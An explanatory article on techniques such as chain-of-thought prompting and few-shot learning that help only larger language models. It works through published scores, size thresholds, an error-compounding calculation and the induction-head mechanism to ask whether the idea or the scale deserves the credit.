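# Techniques that help only larger language models, and whether the idea or the scale deserves the credit

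## What it means for a technique to need a large model

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get better answers, researchers can train a bigger model on more text, or they can keep the model they have and change the technique. For example, they can put worked examples in the request, collect several answers and take the most common, or train the model further on its own attempts. Several of these techniques help large models a great deal but do nothing for small ones or make them worse.

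In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues tested models of very different sizes on school math word problems. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets. Wei, Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), both of which began with solved problems. One version gave only the answer to each solved problem. The other gave eight solutions that spelled out the reasoning before the answer, a format the researchers call a chain of thought.

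On the GSM8K test set, the smallest model in Google's LaMDA family, with 420 million parameters, scored 2.6% with the plain prompt and 0.4% with the reasoning. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% to 56.9%. *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) gives the size of the test set as 1,319 questions, so the small model dropped from about 34 right answers to about 5, while the large one rose from about 236 to about 750.

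### Size, compute and kinds of training

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and "model size" here means how many of them there are. According to Our World in Data, the parameter counts of AI models have roughly doubled every year since 2010. Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. It depends on the size of the model and also on how much text the model reads, which engineers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb for ordinary models is

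training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and read about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOPs.

"Scale" covers parameters, training data and training compute together. Many model families of the early 2020s used the same amount of training text for every size of model, so parameters and training compute rose together, and it made little difference which one a researcher plotted. But the two can vary separately. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's Gopher but took about as much compute to train, because it was trained on far more text.

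A base model has learned only to predict text. A researcher can then prompt it, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or train it further, which changes them. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, and training the model further on examples of a task is called fine-tuning.

The difference matters for any statement about the size a technique needs. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model of 6 billion parameters on GSM8K's training problems. It solved 20.6% of the test when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it went straight to the answer. Yet when Wei and colleagues merely prompted a GPT model of 6.7 billion parameters to write out its steps, its score fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. At nearly the same size, writing out the steps helped the model that had practised it and hurt the one that had only seen it in the prompt. (Cobbe's models could also call on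 a calculator while writing their steps, which may account for part of their advantage.)

### The gain as a curve

The gain of a technique is a model's accuracy with the technique minus its accuracy without it, in percentage points. Worked out for each model in a family, it becomes a curve against size. For chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, the three PaLM models give:

| PaLM model | Without | With | Gain |
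|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

The size threshold is the point where this curve rises above zero. For PaLM it lies between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and it can't be located more exactly with only three models. The loss at 8 billion is about ten questions, which chance could easily produce, so "no effect" describes that result better than "harm". The loss for the 420-million-parameter LaMDA model is too large to attribute to chance.

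The model size at which a technique starts to help also depends on the task. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, the same 8-billion-parameter PaLM model gained 4.3 points from the same eight examples. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular model family, task and measure of success, and the claim that chain of thought "needs 100 billion parameters" is incomplete without all three.

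### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), gave the standard form of the idea that some techniques work only above a certain model size. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It also calls a technique emergent if, compared with the same model without it, the technique brings no improvement or makes performance worse until the model is large enough.

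This second definition is looser than it looks. For an ability, the survey describes a curve in which performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. (Other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way the tests are scored.) For a technique, only the sign of the difference between performance with and without it has to change. That can happen when two smooth curves cross, without a sudden jump in either.

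The survey lists the scale at which each technique first paid off. A selection:

| Technique | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad: fine-tuning a model to write intermediate results, on 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Using supplied reference text to check facts | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Asking the model how likely its own answer is to be true | Anthropic | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
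| Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought on mathematics word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought with no worked examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Adding explanations after the answers in the prompt's examples | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

From top to bottom, the parameter counts differ by a factor of 7,000 and the compute by a factor of more than 5,000. Some of that spread comes from differences between the tasks. Column addition is a narrow procedure, and the scratchpad models were fine-tuned on it, whereas Gopher had to use explanations given only in the prompt.

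Some of the spread also comes from which model sizes existed. Each figure is the size of the smallest tested model that benefited, so the benefit could begin anywhere between that size and the next smaller one tested. For LaMDA, the next smaller model had 8 billion parameters. In the GPT series used in the chain-of-thought experiments, the next size below 175 billion was 6.7 billion. The entries at 52, 175 and 280 billion are each the largest model in their family and are best read as upper limits.

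Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability" and that better training data could lower it. They cited 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did little better than guessing, while PaLM with only 62 billion did better than chance. They suggested PaLM's training text and its way of encoding digits as possible reasons. Nobody had tested the differences one at a time, because training that many large models would have cost too much.

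Instruction fine-tuning is another case. In the first experiments, it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

Researchers have also suspected that a task needed a new architecture when it didn't. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture might be the cause and proposed a different design. PaLM later did better than chance without that redesign, once it was scaled up from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

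Newer models can do this kind of reasoning with far fewer parameters, but the compute needed has fallen much less. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a base model with 0.6 billion parameters scores 59.6% on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt. That is slightly above PaLM's score with eight examples and 900 times as many parameters. However, the Qwen model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs by the rule of thumb above. This is roughly a twentieth of PaLM's compute, and it matches the table's figure for the smallest LaMDA model that gained from a chain of thought on word problems.

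This comparison is loose. The Qwen team gives no score without the worked steps, so its figure shows accuracy with them but does not directly measure the gain from them. Its training text also included synthetic mathematics written by a specialised model, which must have helped on a mathematics test. But parameter count alone now predicts very little. Google's Gemma 3 base model with 1 billion parameters scored 2.2% when the Qwen team ran it through the same evaluation.

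Forecasts of the model size a task requires can be wrong by a factor of more than a million if they assume that methods won't change. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues made what they called a naive straight-line extrapolation from their fine-tuning results and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, but Qwen's 4-billion-parameter base model solves 87.8%.

### The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson

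Most arguments about what size contributes rest on two general claims. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which Gwern Branwen set out in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger networks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate this from the weaker claim that a model's prediction error falls as a power law of training compute. They argue that only the weaker claim can be refuted, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, describes the everyday idea that a bigger model with more compute gets better as the foundation of the whole AI industry, but says it leaves out a good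 deal of detail.

The "bitter lesson" is a claim about research strategy. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI history that general methods that use growing computation, above all search and learning, eventually far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, built-in knowledge helped at first, but the gains levelled off and it then hindered further progress.

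A technique that works only above a certain model size has no obvious place in either the view that credits ideas or the view that credits scale. The eight handwritten examples in a chain-of-thought prompt are a kind of human knowledge, and they help more as computation grows. That prompt raised PaLM's score on the GSM8K math benchmark from 17.9% to 56.9% without any change in the model's size.

### Where the credit could go

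One could credit the idea for PaLM's 39-point gain, because adding the worked reasoning more than triples the 540-billion-parameter model's accuracy without changing any of its parameters.

Another answer is that scale deserves the credit. With the same prompt, including the reasoning, accuracy rises from 4.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 56.9% for the 540-billion-parameter one. The small model had access to the same idea but did not benefit from it.

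Both calculations are correct, but they count many of the same points. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter model with the plain prompt, adding reasoning alone lowers the score by 0.8 points, and increasing the size alone raises it by 13.0. Doing both raises it by 52.0. About 40 of those points appear only when both are present, so they can't be credited to either the idea or the scale alone.

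## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the solved examples that come before the question. In Wei and colleagues' introductory example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt gives this problem followed by the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt puts the working before the answer: Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with the same unsolved problem, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

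After the ordinary prompt, the model follows the format of the example and writes only a number, 27, which is wrong. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it follows a format that includes intermediate steps. It writes that 23 − 20 leaves 3 apples, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer is 9.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model produces one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step just as it uses the numbers in the question, which it can't do if it has to answer immediately.

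One of the researchers wrote the eight examples for the mathematics tests by hand, and the exact wording didn't matter much. The largest LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5% on GSM8K with the ordinary prompt and 14.3% with these examples. It scored 15.5% and 17.6% when two co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same eight problems, and a little under 13% with examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems. Wording mattered more on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. The model scored 99.6% on this puzzle with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's.

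The reasoning in the examples doesn't have to be correct. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point to earlier experiments in which examples with wrong steps still helped. In others, researchers gave no examples and simply added the words "let's think step by step". Li and colleagues conclude that the form of the prompt matters at least as much as its content.

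### The 2022 results and the 100-billion rule

The table shows the GSM8K scores alongside those on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step word problems. All scores are percentages.

| Model | GSM8K without | GSM8K with | MultiArith without | MultiArith with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 420 million parameters | 2.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
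| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

Wei and colleagues' own tables show that chain-of-thought prompting helped smaller models, which contradicts their conclusion that it brings gains only in models of around 100 billion parameters. PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained on both GSM8K and MultiArith, by 66 points on the latter. PaLM with 8 billion parameters improved from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith. It also gained between 1.5 and 4.3 points on four of the five main mathematics benchmarks, all except GSM8K.

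The paper's appendix gives a weaker version of the rule, that chain of thought hurts most models below 10 billion parameters. This fits the results better, but the effect still depends on the model family. The same prompt that helped the 8-billion-parameter PaLM lowered the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA's MultiArith score from 5.2% to 2.4%. Something besides the parameter count must therefore matter, and the training text is again one candidate.

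Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered the accuracy of some large models. LaMDA with 137 billion parameters dropped from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and GPT-3 with 175 billion dropped from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of common-sense questions. On single-step word problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, which makes sense because there is hardly any working to write.

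### What goes wrong in small models

A model runs its whole network once for every token, so a longer answer gives it more computation. To test whether the extra computation alone explains the gain, Wei and colleagues prompted the model to produce a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model scored 6.4% with the dots and 6.5% with the ordinary prompt. The largest PaLM model gained nothing from the dots either.

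Two other variations failed. When LaMDA gave the answer before the reasoning, it scored 6.1%, so the examples don't work merely by bringing out relevant knowledge. When it wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. Equations did help on some easier problems, but GSM8K problems are hard to turn into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation multiplied the 20 minutes by 0.25, and its answer was 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it got 5 points for the second period and 9 altogether.

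The result with the dots no longer holds for every model. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from meaningless filler either, but it warns that larger models might. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that some now do. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku went from 9.7% to 10.3%, which could be chance. Filler is therefore another technique that helps only stronger models, though not all of them. On arithmetic problems, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

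If the content of the steps matters, their quality should too. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which the largest LaMDA model had reached the right answer, and the reasoning was sound in all but one or two. They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers. In 46% of these, the reasoning was almost right, with one arithmetic error, mixed-up symbol or missing step. The rest contained serious misunderstandings or were incoherent.

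"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examines 45 problems that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model got wrong. In 20 of them the model misunderstood the problem, in 18 it left out a step, and the other 7 included invented facts and repetitive text. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter model first converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. In another problem, the smaller model added a delivery service's fees to a grocery bill but forgot the tip.

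The larger model fixed many errors of all three kinds. But 45 errors is a small sample, and any model with a higher score will fix some of a weaker model's errors, whatever caused them. Chain of thought also helps the 62-billion-parameter model a great deal. The comparison therefore shows which mistakes become rarer with size, but doesn't directly explain why the technique lowers the scores of much smaller models.

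*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that small models often never arrived at a usable answer, because they repeated themselves or strayed from the problem. The scores on AQuA fit this. Each AQuA question has five options, so guessing gives about 20%. The smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5% when it answered directly and 8.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. A model that always picked an option would be unlikely to score so far below chance, so many of its answers probably contained no valid choice.

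Small models also had trouble following a procedure shown in the prompt. One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples demonstrated every step, and the model only had to repeat those steps with new names. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model got less than 20% right, while the 62-billion-parameter model got about 85% and the largest about 99%.

Weak arithmetic was another problem. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, scored 16.6% on MAWPS when it answered directly and 19.1% with a chain of thought. When the researchers used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in its written steps, its score rose to 42.7%. The model had often chosen the right calculations but made mistakes in carrying them out. On GSM8K, the calculator raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so there the model usually failed because it chose the wrong calculations.

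### How errors compound

A simple calculation shows how better steps can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose a problem takes n steps. The model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The written solution is then correct with probability pⁿ. If the model's direct answer is correct with probability d, writing out the steps helps when

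pⁿ > d, or equivalently p > d^(1/n).

If a problem has five steps and a model that answers directly is right 5% of the time, chain-of-thought prompting matches that accuracy when the model has about a 55% chance of getting each step right (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that all five are right | Gain over a 5% direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.0% | −4.0 points |
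| 0.55 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | +11.8 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | +27.8 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | +54.0 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | +90.1 |

A model that gets 40% of steps right does better by guessing the answer than by writing out its steps, while the reverse is true of a model that gets 90% right. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore goes from hurting performance to helping it, even though the steps become more reliable only gradually.

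The same calculation can estimate step reliability from a model's score. If every GSM8K problem had exactly five steps, PaLM's scores with chain of thought would correspond to a step reliability of about 0.53 for the smallest model, 0.79 for the middle one and 0.89 for the largest. Reliability would have less than doubled from the smallest model to the largest, while the share of correct answers rose about fourteenfold.

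The more accurate a model's direct answers are, the more reliable each step must be for a chain of thought to help. The largest PaLM model answered 17.9% of GSM8K problems correctly when answering directly, so by this calculation each step would need a reliability of at least 0.71. If a model can already answer 95% of five-step problems directly, the figure is 0.99. On problems a model already answers well, a chain of thought can therefore improve accuracy only a little and can more easily reduce it.

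The formula pⁿ is deliberately crude. It ignores the possibility that a language model corrects its own mistakes, which would make long solutions more reliable than pⁿ predicts. A wrong chain can also reach the right answer by luck. For example, LaMDA was asked how many of 36 penguins are still sunbathing after a third go swimming and a third go into a cave. It calculated that each of those two groups had 12 penguins, then gave the correct answer of 12 without subtracting anything. But a small model that never finishes its solution does worse than the formula predicts.

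The biggest simplification is using a single value of p for every step. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports tests of sixteen models on simple, unbranched logical chains. Most of the models, including small ones, had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 links. An independent 1% risk of error at each link would have reduced accuracy at 64 links to about 53%. Length alone therefore does not explain why small models fail. Reliability depends on the type of step, and the steps in word problems include working out what a sentence means, which was the most common source of error in the PaLM sample.

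The calculation also assumes that direct answers are usually wrong. One reason to expect this on problems with many steps is theoretical. Today's language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers, and each token passes through the stack once. A transformer can do many calculations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems if it answers immediately. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve, because each token carries a result back to the first layer. The proof allows the network's width to grow with the logarithm of the input length. With no limit on the number of written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation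 that a computer can, according to the review *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Li and colleagues checked this by training transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which a network can do in parallel. The other three, such as repeatedly squaring a number, appear to require each result before the next step can begin. Ordinary transformers needed many layers for these three tasks or failed entirely, while transformers that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded with only a few. The theorem can't explain the size threshold, because it guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, for small networks as well as large ones, and training may not find them.

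*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) concludes that models should need written steps for tasks that require a lot of serial computation. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested a similar idea on three models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. It also kept accuracy roughly level as problems needed more sequential steps, whereas accuracy fell without it. These results match the theory only broadly, because the formal limit Kurtulush started from applies to prompts far longer than any that could physically exist.

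### Where the gain fades and where it turns into harm

In Kurtulush's results, the smaller models gained the most from chain of thought, the reverse of the pattern in 2022. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 23.1% to 91.1%, a gain of 68 points, while the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 39.9% to 93.8%, a gain of 54. Both did so well with written steps that the difference in gains came almost entirely from the larger model's better direct answers. Kurtulush limited those direct answers to 32 tokens, and Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the measured gain depends heavily on how firmly the experimenter prevents the model from reasoning when it is meant to answer directly.

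On simple tasks, the gain can disappear in larger models. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, studied the Qwen3 family, whose models can answer directly or first write a long chain of thought in a "thinking" mode. On mathematics problems for first-graders, this mode raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 87.7% to 97.4%, but the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 99.5% without it. Across simple mathematics, date and logic problems, the gain was largest in models below 4 to 8 billion parameters and mostly faded above that.

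Harder problems gave a different result. The researchers started with questions such as what the date is 10 years and 1 month after February 1068. They then made the questions harder by giving the interval in days, as in 3,674 days after February 26, 1068. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with thinking.

| Qwen3 model | Easy dates without | Easy dates with | Hard dates without | Hard dates with |
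|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 5.0 | 35.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 4 billion | 91.7 | 97.1 | 2.7 | 59.7 |
| 14 billion | 92.6 | 94.4 | 8.4 | 88.1 |
| 32 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 17.6 | 82.7 |
| 235 billion | 95.9 | 99.4 | 32.2 | 52.5 |

The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than 2 points on the easy dates and 80 on the hard ones. The size above which thinking "stops helping" therefore depends on the task, as does the size at which it starts to help. On GSM8K, which is between the two in difficulty, thinking added between 12 and 27 points at every size from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend. Written steps contribute more than these gains show, because the models still wrote around 100 words per problem with thinking switched off, so the comparison was between short and long working.

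The largest model scored 52.5% on hard dates, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a limit on how well it can represent the rules of the calendar. But a model of the same family with a seventeenth of the parameters reached 88.1%, so the cause can't be a lack of size. The largest model also wrote about a quarter less text on these problems than the 14-billion-parameter one, so it may have stopped too early.

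Thinking made little difference at any model size when a question called for a fact rather than a calculation, because a chain of thought can't supply a fact the model never learned. On a test of obscure facts, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.75% without thinking and 7.25% with it.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, compares telling commercial models to think step by step with telling them to answer directly. The researchers used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and asked each question 25 times. Among models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step request raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the improvement was 4.4%, which could have been chance.

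Reasoning models, which developers train to write a chain of thought before answering, benefited much less from being asked for one. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse. The request also made these models take 20 to 80% longer to reply.

Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions a model answered correctly on all 25 attempts. By that measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2% when it reasoned step by step, even though asking for such reasoning generally improved average accuracy. They attribute the drop to longer answers, which introduce occasional mistakes on questions the model would otherwise get right. The compounding calculation predicts the same effect on questions where the direct answer is already reliable.

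In small models that write computer code, the prompt can still do real damage. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, added a comment asking for step-by-step thinking to 164 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models, in two versions: the base models, and models that the developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The change in percentage points was:

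| Qwen2.5-Coder | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +13.4 | −15.2 |
| 7 billion | +16.5 | −0.6 |
| 14 billion | +28.7 | +2.4 |

Part of the harm to the smallest instruction-tuned model came from the researchers' 512-token limit on answers. When asked to think, the model wrote longer explanations, and the limit cut off 15 of its answers instead of 2. None of those worked. But accuracy also fell by 14.4 points among the answers that fit within the limit, so the reasoning must have made some of the code worse.

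At 1.5 billion parameters, then, the same request raised the base model's score from 9.8% to 23.2% but lowered the instruction-tuned version's score from 64.6% to 49.4%. The base model's score was already too low to fall far. With the request, the instruction-tuned version still solved more than twice as many problems as the base model. This comparison makes it hard to give a single size at which chain of thought starts to help with code, even within one model family and on one benchmark.

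On the same 164 problems, Kurtulush found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters by 28.7 points and raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model by 23.2. The loss is far larger than the 0.6 points that Ghoshal and colleagues found for the coding model of the same size. The gain is also suspect, because the larger model scored only 62.2% when answering directly, while the smaller one scored 74.4%. Kurtulush allowed 256 tokens for a direct answer, which may have cut off some of the larger model's programs.

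A similar reversal appears in models that answer questions about images. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), step-by-step prompting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3.9 points on average and raised the larger model's by 5.2. But the paper tested this only on 375 cases in which the smaller model had beaten the larger one with direct answers. Some of those wins must have been luck, so retesting with any new prompt would tend to narrow the smaller model's lead. The true effect of the reasoning is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

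Chain-of-thought can also make larger models less accurate. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, whether strings of letters were palindromes. With four solved examples in the prompt, it was right 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% of the time with it. The model could nearly always answer immediately, and thinking gave it more chances to make a mistake.

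### From the prompt into training

Chain-of-thought prompting, as introduced in 2022, needed worked examples written for the purpose. The phrase "let's think step by step" soon made the examples unnecessary for many tasks. Developers also fine-tune models on step-by-step solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues had already done in 2021. A model fine-tuned on enough of these solutions writes out its steps without being prompted to.

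The next change was to train models on their own reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes the standard method for mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. Training then adjusts the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Because the reward depends only on the answer, nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to copy.

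Bhaskar and colleagues extended the method to open-ended requests, such as planning meals or drafting an outline, where no program can check the answer. They used a second model, trained on human preferences, to score the responses. For every model they trained to think first, they trained another in the same way but without the thinking, so comparing the two shows what the written reasoning added.

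A thinking prompt didn't help base models before any of this training. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 3.4 across seven benchmarks with an ordinary prompt and 1.4 with the thinking prompt. After reinforcement learning, the version without thinking averaged 25.4 and the version with it averaged 28.7. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters followed the same pattern, averaging 11.9 without thinking and 10.6 with it before training, then 33.5 without and 36.4 with it afterward. In both cases, written reasoning went from a small loss to a gain of about 3 points with no change in model size.

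Asking models to reason step by step became redundant as developers built that reasoning into them. When Meincke and colleagues gave models no instruction about how to answer, many of them reasoned step by step anyway. Larni and colleagues say that mid-sized models with downloadable weights come with a switch for the thinking mode as standard. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer turn the reasoning off in flagship models.

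The small effects that Meincke and colleagues measured in reasoning models therefore come from the request for reasoning and tell us little about the value of the reasoning itself. Greenblatt's experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 come closer to measuring that value. The model solved 45% of the competition problems when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could first write up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

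## Learning from examples in the prompt

Putting worked problems in a chain-of-thought prompt is one kind of few-shot prompting, which also works with plain question-and-answer pairs. Given "sea → mer", "bread → pain" and "cheese →", a language model will usually continue with "fromage". The examples change the model's prediction without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

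Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They tested each model with an instruction but no examples (zero-shot), with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. The table gives the gain in percentage points from zero-shot to few-shot for four of the eight models.

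| Task | 125 million parameters | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | +3.7 | +16.9 | +25.3 | +27.1 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | +4.0 | +16.1 | +25.1 | +34.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | +2.8 | +11.0 | +15.7 | +6.9 |
| Two-digit addition | +1.3 | +7.8 | +40.1 | +23.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | −20.7 | +11.0 | +8.8 | +10.2 |
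| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

On WebQuestions, adding examples to the prompt raised the largest model's score from 14.4% to 41.5% and the smallest model's from 1.8% to 5.5%. The largest model gained about seven times as many percentage points, though both scores roughly tripled. The gain from examples didn't always grow with model size. On TriviaQA and addition, it was largest at 13 billion parameters, because the largest model already did well without examples. On HellaSwag, examples made almost no difference at any size.

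On LAMBADA, a prompt with 15 examples lowered the smallest model's score and raised the largest's, but the zero-shot and few-shot prompts differed in more than the examples. The zero-shot prompt left the model to continue the passage, while the few-shot prompt put a blank in place of the last word and showed 15 blanks already filled in. The smallest model scored 42.7% with the plain passage and 22.0% with either one or 15 filled-in examples. The largest scored 76.2% with the plain passage, 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with 15. So the unfamiliar format hurt both models at first, and only the larger one recovered as examples were added. The effect also didn't switch from harmful to helpful at a single model size, since the model with 760 million parameters gained 2 or 3 points while the one with 1.3 billion lost 6.6.

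Brown and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model improved from 3.2% to 12.6% on WebQuestions when given examples in the prompt. This contradicts a common summary, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that in-context learning originally emerged in models with around 100 billion parameters. Looking for one threshold is also a mistake, because "in-context learning" covers at least three abilities: copying a pattern from the prompt, recognising a task from training, and following examples that contradict the training.

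### Copying a pattern

The simplest thing a model can do with its prompt is to continue a pattern that is already there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this ability to pairs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. If each word is one token, the process is:

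1. A head in an earlier layer has copied into every position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" therefore holds the information "comes after Mrs".
2. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records and finds a match at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

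This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. It also causes mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after they formed induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" the previous two times it appeared.

The induction head depends on the earlier head's output, so an ordinary transformer must have at least two layers to form one. One-layer models did not develop the mechanism until Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position could directly use information about the one before it.

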